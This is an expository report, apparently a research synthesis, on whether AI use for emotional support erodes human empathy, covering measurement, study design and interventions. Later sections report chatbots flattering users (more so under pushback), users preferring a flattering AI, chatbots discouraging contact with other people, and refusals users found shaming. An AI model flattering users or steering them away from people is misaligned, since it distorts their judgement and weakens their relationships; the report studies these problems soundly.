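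The test takes a long time to do properly. *Empathic accuracy in individuals at ultra-high risk for psychosis* used only four of the 40 available videos to keep the whole assessment within two hours. With so few clips, one speaker who hides her feelings can lower everyone's score, and a viewer whose sister talks like one of the speakers has an advantage. The dial also records only whether feelings are good or bad, so a viewer who mistook guilt for grief could still get a perfect score.

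The Multifaceted Empathy Test uses 40 photographs of people showing emotion. *Impaired Cognitive Empathy in Outpatients with Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain* describes how participants choose which of four words best fits the person's emotion, then rate how aroused the picture makes them feel and how concerned they are for the person. The test therefore measures accuracy in recognizing emotions separately from shared feeling and concern. But in the one study of the test that Lima and Osório reviewed, the accuracy part had weak internal consistency.

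*Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* compared this test with a questionnaire. The two measures' scores for understanding others' feelings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.06), while their scores for sharing those feelings were moderately related (0.31). The test's score for sharing feelings is itself based on self-ratings, so the moderate correlation doesn't show that people judge their own feelings accurately.

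It is also unclear how much any of these tests reveal about empathy in ordinary life. *Measures of empathy and compassion* describes the link between laboratory tasks and real-world settings as unknown.

### Conversations and the people in them

Expressed empathy is easiest to score from a recorded conversation. In the Lend an Ear experiment in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, the scoring model rated each of the six behaviours from 1 to 5, so overall scores could run from −12 to 12. In first conversations they ran from −11 to 12, with a standard deviation of 4.1. This wide spread leaves room to detect a decline. But scores also depend on the partner and the topic, and a scorer with only the words will miss nods, as happened with the British cancer doctors.

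The person receiving the comfort can rate it too. In *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* (Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues, 2018), 945 Brazilian patients rated 51 doctors on two scales. The doctors' self-rated Jefferson scores correlated with the patients' ratings at 0.23 and 0.01, neither clearly different from zero. With so few doctors, the true correlation with the first scale could still be above 0.4. But *Empathy in Practice*, a study of 40 doctors in South India, also found no correlation.

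Patients' ratings also have problems. The two patient scales in the Brazilian study correlated at only 0.56, so the choice of scale could change the result. The average score on the shorter scale was 30.6 out of 35, which makes it hard to tell a good doctor from an excellent one.

On the longer scale, doctors averaged 43.5 at a private clinic and 38.2 at a public one, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Differences between the doctors may explain some of this gap, but so may waiting times and rushed appointments. A doctor who moved from the private clinic to the public one could score much lower without having become less empathetic.

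Friends see more of a person's ordinary behaviour than patients do. Yet of the 23 instruments that Lima and Osório reviewed, only the Active-Empathic Listening Scale had a version that someone else could fill in. Using friends' reports in a large study would be practical. *Are Empathic People Better Adjusted?* collected reports on 1,126 Canadian students from 2,205 people, though these were about the students' adjustment rather than their empathy. But friends often rate each other kindly, and a friend who has started confiding in a chatbot has fewer chances to see how the person responds.

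No single instrument covers every component, so a study would need several:

| Component | A reasonable measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | Participants list what someone in a described situation might feel, and why | Talkative people list more |
| Empathic accuracy | Participants' guesses or dial ratings, compared with the speaker's own account | A few strangers on video may be unusually easy or hard to read |
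| Vicarious affect | Participants' ratings of their own feelings while watching someone in distress | People may report the feelings they think they should have |
| Compassion | Whether participants give up time or money to help | People differ in how much they can spare |
| Expressed empathy | A scored conversation with an actor | Scorers may reward stock phrases and miss gestures |
| Propensity | Comfort that participants offer without being asked | People can't offer it if nobody mentions a problem |

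### Telling lost ability from lost propensity

Researchers could separate people's ability to empathize from their tendency to do so by testing each person twice in one session, first without prompting and then after asking them to empathize. They could adapt the design that Meffert used with people with psychopathy.

In the first test, a participant might plan a birthday party by video with an actor posing as another participant. Partway through, the actor mentions that her dog died yesterday. Raters score whether the participant responds and how well. In the second test, the participant talks to someone else who is upset, with instructions to be as supportive as possible and a bonus for doing well. The unprompted test has to come first because the instructions in the second test reveal what the researchers are studying.

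| Unprompted score | Score when asked | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than before | Same as before | Propensity has fallen |
| Lower | Lower | Ability has fallen, and perhaps propensity too |
| Same | Lower | The participant is tired of the test, or has lost skills that a brief remark doesn't require |
| Same | Same | Any decline is too small to detect |

The retired nurse who sends her friends to a chatbot but can still comfort them well belongs in the first row of the table. Without the bonus, people who didn't try would look as though they had lost the ability. Researchers would also need a new story for each round and would have to wait until the end of the study to explain the deception. Otherwise, participants would anticipate it in later rounds.

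### A study that could answer the question

A good study would recruit adults who already use AI for emotional support and ask each to name two friends willing to take part. The friends matter because they are the ones who lose practice at listening. It could run like this:

1. Everyone, including the friends, takes the tests in a supervised room or on a supervised video call, without access to AI.
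2. The researchers randomly assign half the AI users to receive encouragement to take their troubles to people instead, through weekly reminders and small payments. The other half carry on as usual.
3. With participants' permission, software on their devices records how often they discuss feelings with AI and how often they have it write supportive messages. It stores counts rather than the conversations.
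4. For one week each month, participants and their friends report every evening how many people they comforted and how many comforted them.
5. Everyone repeats the tests after six months and after a year, with new actors and new videos. A second year would be better still.
6. Everyone then gets the same short course of coaching and takes the tests once more.

Encouraging people with reminders is more realistic than a ban, though some will ignore the reminders. Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for two weeks, but few people would accept a year-long block, and it could be dangerous for someone with nobody else to talk to.

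Researchers can correct for this if the encouragement affects empathy only by changing how people use AI. Suppose 80% of the usual-use group confide in AI during the year, compared with 40% of the encouraged group, and the encouraged group ends up 0.04 standard deviations more empathic. The encouragement changed the behaviour of 40% of people, so the estimated effect of not confiding in AI on those people is 0.04 divided by 0.4, or 0.1 standard deviations. But paying people to call friends could also make them better listeners even if their AI use didn't change, which would make this estimate too high.

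The evening reports test whether lack of practice is the cause. If the usual-use group's scores fall but they and their friends comfort people as often as before, the cause is probably something else. Counting only the support people receive would not show how often they comfort others.

The coaching at the end helps show what kind of loss has occurred. If heavy AI users start behind but catch up after an hour of coaching, they were probably rusty, because people tend to relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it. If they stay behind, the loss may be deeper, or they may never have had the skill. Baseline scores help distinguish between those two possibilities. The coaching would have to avoid teaching people the test, because that might raise everyone's scores and hide the difference.

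Thirteen-year-olds' empathy scores should rise as they grow up, so a failure to develop would appear as a slower rise rather than a fall. One year would probably be too short to detect this. Researchers should not encourage children to rely on AI just to find out whether it harms them, but they could encourage some existing users to cut down.

### How many people it would need

The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. With two equal groups, each group needs about 15.7 divided by d² participants, where d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d.

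| True difference (d) | People per group at the end | Per group at the start, if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 129 | 185 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 562 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,243 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,972 |

Counsellors who had no coaching after training lost 0.35 in three months. AI users have probably lost much less practice than a comparison with them implies, so a difference of 0.1 is a more sensible target. If stopping AI use would improve people's scores by 0.2 but only half of those encouraged to stop do so, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.1 and the study needs four times as many people.

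One reason to test people at the start, even though random assignment should make the groups similar, is that the study then needs fewer people. If people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half of the variation in the last (0.7² = 0.49). The study would then need about 800 people per group instead of 1,570.

Even so, the cost would be high. With 3,140 AI users and a half-hour conversation at each of the four rounds, actors would spend 6,280 hours pretending to be upset, not counting their conversations with the friends. An AI partner would be far cheaper, but then the study would measure how people comfort a machine. A compromise would be to use AI partners for everyone and also use human actors for a few hundred people chosen at random, to check whether the two give similar results.

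A small study that finds no decline would be weak evidence that there is none. With 100 people per group, researchers would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

### Whether one person has changed

It is much harder to tell whether a particular person has declined. If a nurse scores 6 on a conversation like those in Lend an Ear one year and 2 the next, she may have become less empathic, or she may have slept badly before the second conversation.

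The reliable change index compares the difference between two scores with the difference that measurement error alone would produce:

reliable change index = (second score − first score) ÷ (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

SD is the standard deviation of people's scores and r is the reliability of the test. With the standard deviation of 4.1 from Lend an Ear and an assumed reliability of 0.7, the denominator is 4.1 × √0.6, or about 3.18. The nurse's index is −4 ÷ 3.18, or −1.26. By convention, a change counts as reliable only if the index is below −1.96 or above 1.96, so her score would have to change by more than 6.2 points.

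The AI coach in Lend an Ear raised scores by 2.9 points on average, so a nurse could lose twice that much without crossing the threshold. The threshold depends on the assumed reliability, and would be 8.0 points if the reliability were 0.5 and 3.6 if it were 0.9.

If the nurse had four conversations each year and averaged the scores, measurement error would halve and the threshold would fall to about 3.1 points. Kumar and colleagues similarly averaged the scores from the two conversations that followed coaching.

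Some people will cross the threshold by chance. In Lend an Ear's control group, 4.5% crossed it in either direction, close to the 5% the method allows. If a hospital tested 400 nurses whose empathy had not changed, about ten would appear to have declined. The index also doesn't identify the cause of a change. If this year's actor was harder to comfort than last year's, half the nurses might appear to have declined.

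### How a result could mislead

Lonely or socially awkward people may be more likely to choose AI, which could make heavy users look less empathic even if AI had no effect on them. Random assignment deals with this as long as people don't drop out of the groups for different reasons. Without it, researchers should at least check whether users' empathy scores were already falling before they started using AI.

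Participants may also use AI secretly during the tests. Kumar and colleagues excluded 26 people who admitted it. They then ran an AI-text detector on a sample of 200 remaining conversations, and it flagged about 10% of participants' texts. Some of these were probably false alarms. But if one in ten heavy AI users cheated and scored two standard deviations higher as a result, their group's average would rise by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to hide a real decline of the same size. Supervised, spoken tests would make cheating much harder.

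A scorer may favour wording that people have picked up from chatbots. Someone who has often read "it sounds like" may start using it without understanding anyone better. In Lend an Ear, the highest-scoring tenth of human conversations were more alike than a random selection. This could mean that good comforting is fairly conventional or that the scoring favours convention. To find out, researchers could ask the people being comforted how well the participant understood them, and compare the scores with tests of empathic accuracy.

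Self-ratings can also mislead. A woman who talks to an always patient chatbot may raise her standards and decide that she is a poor listener, although she listens as well as she did last year. Another may become a worse listener without noticing because her chatbot tells her how thoughtful she is. Researchers can check for changing standards by asking participants to rate the same fictional listener at every round. If those ratings fall along with the self-ratings, participants' standards have probably risen.

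A whole generation's empathy scores can change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic. Two generations might also understand the questions differently. *How does dispositional mindfulness foster prosocial behavior?* found signs that Chinese and Indonesian participants understood the Interpersonal Reactivity Index differently, and advised caution in comparing their average scores. It would be better to compare heavy and light AI users of the same age, tested in the same years.

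### Early signs

Clinics and schools can't wait for a study of 3,000 people, but no one has yet validated an early sign that AI is weakening someone's empathy. Some of the measures below have been validated for other purposes.

| Who could watch | Possible sign | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Patients' ratings of the same doctor fall, in the same kind of appointment | Validated as a rating of consultations, not as a sign of decline |
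| Clinic | Doctors send more AI drafts without changing them | Not validated; shows reliance rather than lost skill |
| Clinic | Doctors do worse in scored conversations without AI | The most direct sign, but one conversation is too noisy |
| School | Fewer pupils can calm a friend or settle a quarrel without a phone | Not validated; teachers may notice only the worst cases |
| Individual | Friends say the person listens less well | The Active-Empathic Listening Scale can measure this, but not why it happened |
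| Individual | The person finds it harder to write a kind message unaided | Not validated; could be lost confidence rather than lost skill |
| Individual | Friends bring the person fewer troubles | Not validated; the friends may be using chatbots, or may have fewer troubles |

A clinic has the best chance of noticing a decline because it has many conversations to compare. It could turn off AI drafts for a random sample of messages each month and have someone score the replies for empathy without knowing when they were written. A steady fall across dozens of doctors would be worth investigating, even if no single doctor's scores had changed reliably. The clinic should also record workload, since exhausted doctors may write curt replies even if they aren't out of practice.

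An individual can use a simpler test: when a friend seems upset, he can guess what she is feeling and then ask her. A few wrong guesses are very weak evidence of a decline.

*When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) describes the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, which, despite its name, scores the behaviour of AI models and can't detect atrophy in their users. Clinical experts and trainees helped to evaluate 42,230 replies from five models to people in counselling conversations. In longer conversations, the models became more directive and asked fewer open questions. The researchers suggest that such replies could encourage users to leave coping and reflection to the AI. A long study could use the benchmark to check whether people whose chatbots do more of the thinking for them lose more skill.

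## How to prevent or reverse a decline

Nobody has shown that using AI weakens people's empathy, so there can't yet be evidence that a particular measure reverses that effect. Researchers can still test whether a measure restores some of the practice people lose by using AI, or increases their empathy in some other way.

The right measure depends on how people lose practice at empathy. Reminding people to ring their friends is meant to help friends who no longer get calls, but it doesn't help a doctor who sends AI drafts all day. Coaching is meant for the doctor and wouldn't help those friends. In the table, "tested on empathy" means researchers scored how empathic people were, and "related outcome" means they measured something else, such as loneliness.

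| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to contact a friend | Friends hear fewer troubles | Related outcome: contact with a trusted person |
| Notices that a chat has turned emotional | People drift into confiding in AI | Untested proposal |
| AI help in preparing for a conversation | People avoid difficult conversations | Tested on empathy, mostly with simulated partners |
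| Less flattery | People make amends less readily | Related outcomes: willingness to apologise, social satisfaction |
| Breaks from AI | People have fewer reasons to talk to each other | Related outcomes: loneliness, contact in person |
| Writing a draft before consulting AI | AI works out what to say | Related outcomes: unaided writing and problem solving |
| Regular unassisted work | AI drafts replace clinicians' own replies | Related outcome: finding growths in the bowel |
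| Coaching with scored recordings | Clinicians' skills slip | Tested on empathy |
| School programmes | Children never learn the skills | Related outcome: social and emotional skills |

### Prompts to contact a friend

Shi and colleagues want AI systems to occasionally suggest that users also share a worry with a friend, relative or professional. They also want chatbots to tell users when a practical conversation has turned into emotional support, and want limits on what chatbots remember from such conversations.

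The best evidence on chatbot prompts to seek support from other people comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 202 American adults with mental health problems in the past year who had used AI for emotional support. People whose chatbot more often suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer had higher odds of having contacted someone they trusted (an odds ratio of 2.00). Suggestions to seek professional or crisis support had no clear link with contacting anyone, including a professional.

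The chatbot's suggestions may not have caused the calls. Someone who is close to their sister probably mentions her to the chatbot, which then suggests calling her, but they might have called her anyway. A trial that randomly switched the suggestions on and off would show whether they lead to more calls.

The wording of a chatbot's suggestion to confide in a friend probably matters too. The most common reason people gave for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden or worry anyone (62%). Asking "Have you thought about telling a friend?" doesn't address that fear. A chatbot could instead ask the student how he would feel if his friend had the same bad day and didn't tell him. Nobody seems to have tested that question, but it fits the finding that people who talked to a stranger found the listener less judgemental than they had expected.

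The other person needn't be a close friend. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Unlike the other two groups, they presumably also had someone to listen to, but loneliness scores don't measure whether they became better listeners.

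ElliQ, a home companion robot designed to combat loneliness, prompts its users to contact loved ones and stay involved in their communities, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Ong likes this approach because it "supports rather than supplants human relationships". To judge whether ElliQ protects empathy, researchers could measure how many extra calls its users make and whether they ask about the other person's week.

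### What AI companies say they do

OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that ChatGPT should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The company had already added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations with signs of emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version.

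These scores rate only what the model writes, and a user may not contact anyone even after reading a perfect reply. In OpenAI's sample reply to someone who prefers AI to people, ChatGPT says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". But it then asks why talking to it feels easier, which invites another message to ChatGPT. Asking whom the person last enjoyed talking to might do more to encourage contact with other people.

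The safeguard also seems aimed at a small group. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The student, who likes his friends but finds the chatbot easier after a bad day, would probably not be among them.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the company's guidance for its models around five values, including human agency. That value is broad enough to justify either encouraging users to call a friend or not interfering if they prefer AI.

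### Less flattery

Companies can also make chatbots less likely to tell users they are right. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for advice about their lives. An automatic grader found flattery in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude flattered people in 18% of conversations where they pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't.

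Anthropic then created artificial conversations in which people pushed back in similar ways and used them to train newer models. When users asked about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered them about half as often as Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this drop came from the new training, since many things change between models. A version of Claude also graded the responses, though staff checked some of its judgements.

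Letting users choose a less flattering chatbot is unlikely to be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled AIs, one that flattered them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best.

Chatbots can flatter people less and still be warm. The three AIs had the same instructions on tone but differed in whether they took the user's side. A chatbot could tell the student that missing his friend's birthday dinner sounds horrible for both of them, then ask what his friend might have thought when he didn't show up.

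### Preparing for a human conversation

In *Heavy reliance on AI for advice may hinder emotional development*, Gonzalez writes that Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab thinks AI should be "the bridge, not the replacement" for human relationships. The student could use a chatbot as a bridge by rehearsing his apology, asking how it might sound to his friend, and then calling the friend.

In the coaching trials, practice with AI feedback made people more empathic, but mostly towards simulated partners. In everyday life, people could also rehearse a call with a chatbot and then not make it, since those who had discussed a problem with a flattering AI felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. Arranging the call before opening the chatbot may help.

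AI can also join a conversation between two people. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides loved ones through shared memories. In a study with 48 people, participants felt their partners were more responsive when Remini guided the conversation than when a simpler chatbot only offered memory prompts. The comparison doesn't show that people need a chatbot to reminisce, but with this kind of AI they still listen to each other.

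### Breaks from AI

In the deactivation experiment, two weeks without AI assistants made people slightly less lonely and increased their contact with others. Zhao and colleagues report that two weeks after the experiment, people who had taken the long break still said they used AI less than the comparison group. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was too small to distinguish from chance, so a break may not change habits for long.

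A break from AI is also hard to stick to. The researchers offered people $80 to go two weeks without AI, but about a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used it at least once. Zhao and colleagues don't recommend giving up AI permanently, because it is useful.

The student might prefer to keep using AI for coursework and just stop confiding in it. That would be easier, but the trial didn't test it, and he could miss out on the contact that comes from asking people practical questions.

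### Rules for writing with AI

Someone who writes supportive messages with AI can keep most of the practice by doing the thinking first. The man with the bereaved colleague could follow these steps:

1. Before opening the chatbot, he writes down what he thinks she feels and two or three sentences he would be willing to say at her desk.
2. He asks the chatbot what he might have missed, and tells it to reply with questions instead of wording.
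3. He revises the note himself.
4. If he still wants to see the chatbot's version, he looks at it only after finishing his own, and notes one thing it does better.

The first step matters most because he would otherwise leave the chatbot to work out how she feels. The second keeps the chatbot from doing that for him, so it might instead ask whether she and her father were close, which would prompt him to recall what he knows about her.

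The evidence for these rules comes mostly from other tasks. In the fractions experiment, people who asked AI for hints later did better on their own than those who asked for answers, but people chose which to ask for, so those who chose hints may have been more motivated from the start. The trainee counsellors did better with feedback on their own replies, but that experiment had no comparison group that used replies written by AI, so it can't show how much better it is to write your own reply first.

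People in the cover-letter experiments seemed to learn from AI's examples, which is a reason not to be too strict. The fourth step still lets him learn this way, but he could lose confidence if he compares every note with a chatbot's.

He could also keep AI out of some conversations, ideally those with people he knows well, because he already knows most of what he needs to reply well and they are likely to tell him if he gets it wrong.

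These rules are harder for some people to follow than others. A person with dyslexia, or one writing in a second language, might never send the note without help. They could still decide what to say and use AI for the spelling and phrasing.

### Coaching in clinics and helplines

A clinic would need six to eight coaching sessions a year, or at least ten hours in all, to match the coaching that kept skills steady in the motivational interviewing studies.

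The schedule below is for a doctor who answers 20 messages a day, 220 days a year, normally with AI drafts. It assumes that writing a reply without a draft takes one extra minute.

| When | What the doctor does | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| January | Four 20-minute conversations with actors, without AI, which raters score | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| February to November | Eight 75-minute coaching sessions in a group of four, using recordings of members' real consultations, with patients' permission | 10 hours |
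| All year | Answers one message in ten without an AI draft | 7 hours 20 minutes |
| Total | | 18 hours 40 minutes |

That is about 1% of an 1,800-hour working year. Group coaching also saves the coach's time. Coaching 20 doctors in five groups would take 50 hours, compared with 200 if the coach saw each doctor alone for the same number of hours.

Most doctors may need less than the ten hours, since the coaching studies were about newly learned skills. A clinic could start with the actors and the unassisted messages, which take under nine hours per doctor, and add coaching if scores fall across the group.

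Regular work without AI may not prevent a decline. The Polish doctors whose detection rates fell still did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after it arrived. If AI did cause the fall, that unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. Switching back and forth may even have contributed to the fall, as the Norwegian researchers suggested. Writing some messages without AI can therefore help people detect a decline, but it isn't a proven way to prevent one.

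Practising without AI can also be unfair to the person who needs help. People in the HAILEY trial tended to prefer replies written with AI suggestions, so a helpline that turned suggestions off to let its volunteers practise might give some distressed people worse replies. A better approach is for volunteers to practise with actors, or to write their own reply before they see the suggestions, and for urgent messages to get the best available help.

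### Teenagers

Schools can teach children social skills whether or not AI has affected them. *The Impact of Enhancing Students' Social and Emotional Learning* (Durlak et al., 2011) pooled studies of 213 school programmes with 270,034 pupils. Pupils who took part improved their social and emotional skills by 0.57 standard deviations more than pupils who did not, and their positive social behaviour by 0.24 more. In the few studies that tested skills again at least six months later, the advantage was 0.26.

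The skills included recognising emotions, taking another person's perspective and resolving conflicts, but also setting goals, so the 0.57 is not an estimate of how much empathy improved. A newer meta-analysis of 424 studies by Cipriano and colleagues (2023), *The state of evidence for social and emotional learning*, also found that pupils' skills improved. Most of this research predates today's chatbots, so it can't show whether a weekly lesson would make up for years of discussing quarrels with AI.

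A programme could help most by giving pupils real disagreements to settle. A thirteen-year-old who has to work out with a classmate why their project went wrong gets an immediate, honest reaction, which few chatbots provide.

Laws on companion chatbots mostly address dangers other than a loss of empathy. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to protect vulnerable users and to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, but a teenager can take that break without talking to anyone.

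Shi and colleagues want the law to say explicitly that it covers general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They also want major platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy use for emotional support goes with less human contact. These audits would be useful even if they didn't measure empathy, because if lack of practice causes empathy to decline, human contact should fall first.

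Other legislation, introduced in 2026, would put parents in charge of how children and teenagers interact with chatbots, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Parents may know whether their child has friends to talk to, which a company usually doesn't. But some children confide in a chatbot because they are having problems with a parent.

Professional guidance has focused on treatment and crises. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, the American Psychological Association has called general-purpose chatbots "unpredictable" at managing crises. That is a good reason not to rely on one in an emergency, but it offers little help to a parent whose healthy son asks ChatGPT about every argument he has.

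### When someone has already declined

The remedy depends on whether the person has lost a skill or never learned it. A man who let chatbots write his letters for ten years may only need to write a few himself and get honest comments on them. A sixteen-year-old who never learned to comfort anyone needs to be taught, with examples and much more practice.

Training in empathy won't help much if people already have the skill but are less inclined to use it. The retired nurse who sends her friends to a chatbot, for example, already knows how to comfort them. If she avoids their troubles because she doubts herself, hearing from a friend how much she once helped might do more good than a course. In the card experiments, people chose empathy more often when they were told they were good at it.

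### What restrictions can cost

Some people who confide in AI have nobody else. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 40% said they turned to AI partly because they had no one they trusted to talk to. Anthropic also found that some people told Claude they could not reach or afford a professional.

One user quoted in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), who manages a disability partly by talking to chatbots, said that losing ChatGPT wouldn't give her more of a social life: "It would just mean I was more alone and more sad." She uses it to save energy for the people she can see, so a ban could reduce her human contact.

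Restrictions would also help empathy least among people who would otherwise confide in no one, because blocking the chatbot wouldn't lead them to talk to a friend instead. The exception is people who have no one to confide in because they stopped calling friends after they started using AI. Even they would lose the chatbot immediately, while repairing a friendship may take months.

Prompts are gentler than bans, but they can still hurt. People interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* described chatbots' refusals as shaming or as the loss of a friend, and some found the standard advice to seek help dismissive. One man who was told to see a doctor felt "infantilized", because he already knew that seeing a doctor was an option. Most of these complaints were about chatbots that had refused to continue, so a friendly suggestion in the middle of a conversation might hurt much less.

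Reminders that a chatbot isn't human carry a similar risk. States such as New York and California have asked companies to add them, according to WUWM. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and a colleague, who argue that such reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated. People who deliberately seek out a chatbot usually know what it is, so the message may only remind them that they are alone. This is an argument, not a trial result, and the researchers accept that well-timed reminders may be useful in some situations.

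A chatbot can reduce these costs by asking whether there is anyone the user would feel comfortable telling, and accepting "no" as an answer. If there is someone, it can help with the first message and keep talking with the user in the meantime. If there isn't, it could suggest a support group or another way to meet people, since the students who texted a stranger became less lonely without needing an existing friend.

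Unrestricted use also has drawbacks. More than half of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed had seen a chatbot encourage or normalise harmful behaviour, reinforce an unfounded belief, or discourage them from talking to others. Companies should stop chatbots from discouraging human contact, even if they don't add prompts to encourage it.

People disagree about how AI should respond to someone thinking about suicide. When participants ranked possible responses, 22% put an immediate connection to a human first and 25% put it last. In a crisis, safety has to come before practice at empathy, so a rule meant to protect social skills shouldn't decide how the AI responds.

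### Who should act before a decline has been shown

Almost everyone is better off with less flattery from AI. Even if AI never harms their empathy, they get more balanced advice about their quarrels and lose only some reassurance that they may not have deserved.

Prompts to contact a friend are worth trying with people who have mentioned someone they trust. They take little effort to provide, and users can ignore them. The chatbot should use them rarely and stop if the user doesn't want them. Breaks from the chatbot make sense for adults who feel they see too little of other people, but the evidence is much too weak to justify imposing breaks on anyone.

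The writing rules matter most for teenagers and for people who send supportive messages every day. The man who sends two condolence notes a year would gain little skill from following the rules. He might follow them anyway, because his colleague may value a note more if it includes his own memory of her father.

Clinics that send many AI-drafted replies to patients should now assess the empathy staff show in a few replies and conversations handled without AI, because they could not recognise a later decline without early scores. Coaching staff in empathy is easier to justify where patients already complain that nobody listens to them, since it could help those patients whether the cause is AI, exhaustion or poor training.

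School programmes that help children get on with one another are worth running even without proof that relying on AI weakens empathy, because children need those skills anyway. Strict limits on chatbots are easier to justify for young children who have caring adults and friends around them than for isolated adults, or for teenagers who have nobody safe to confide in.
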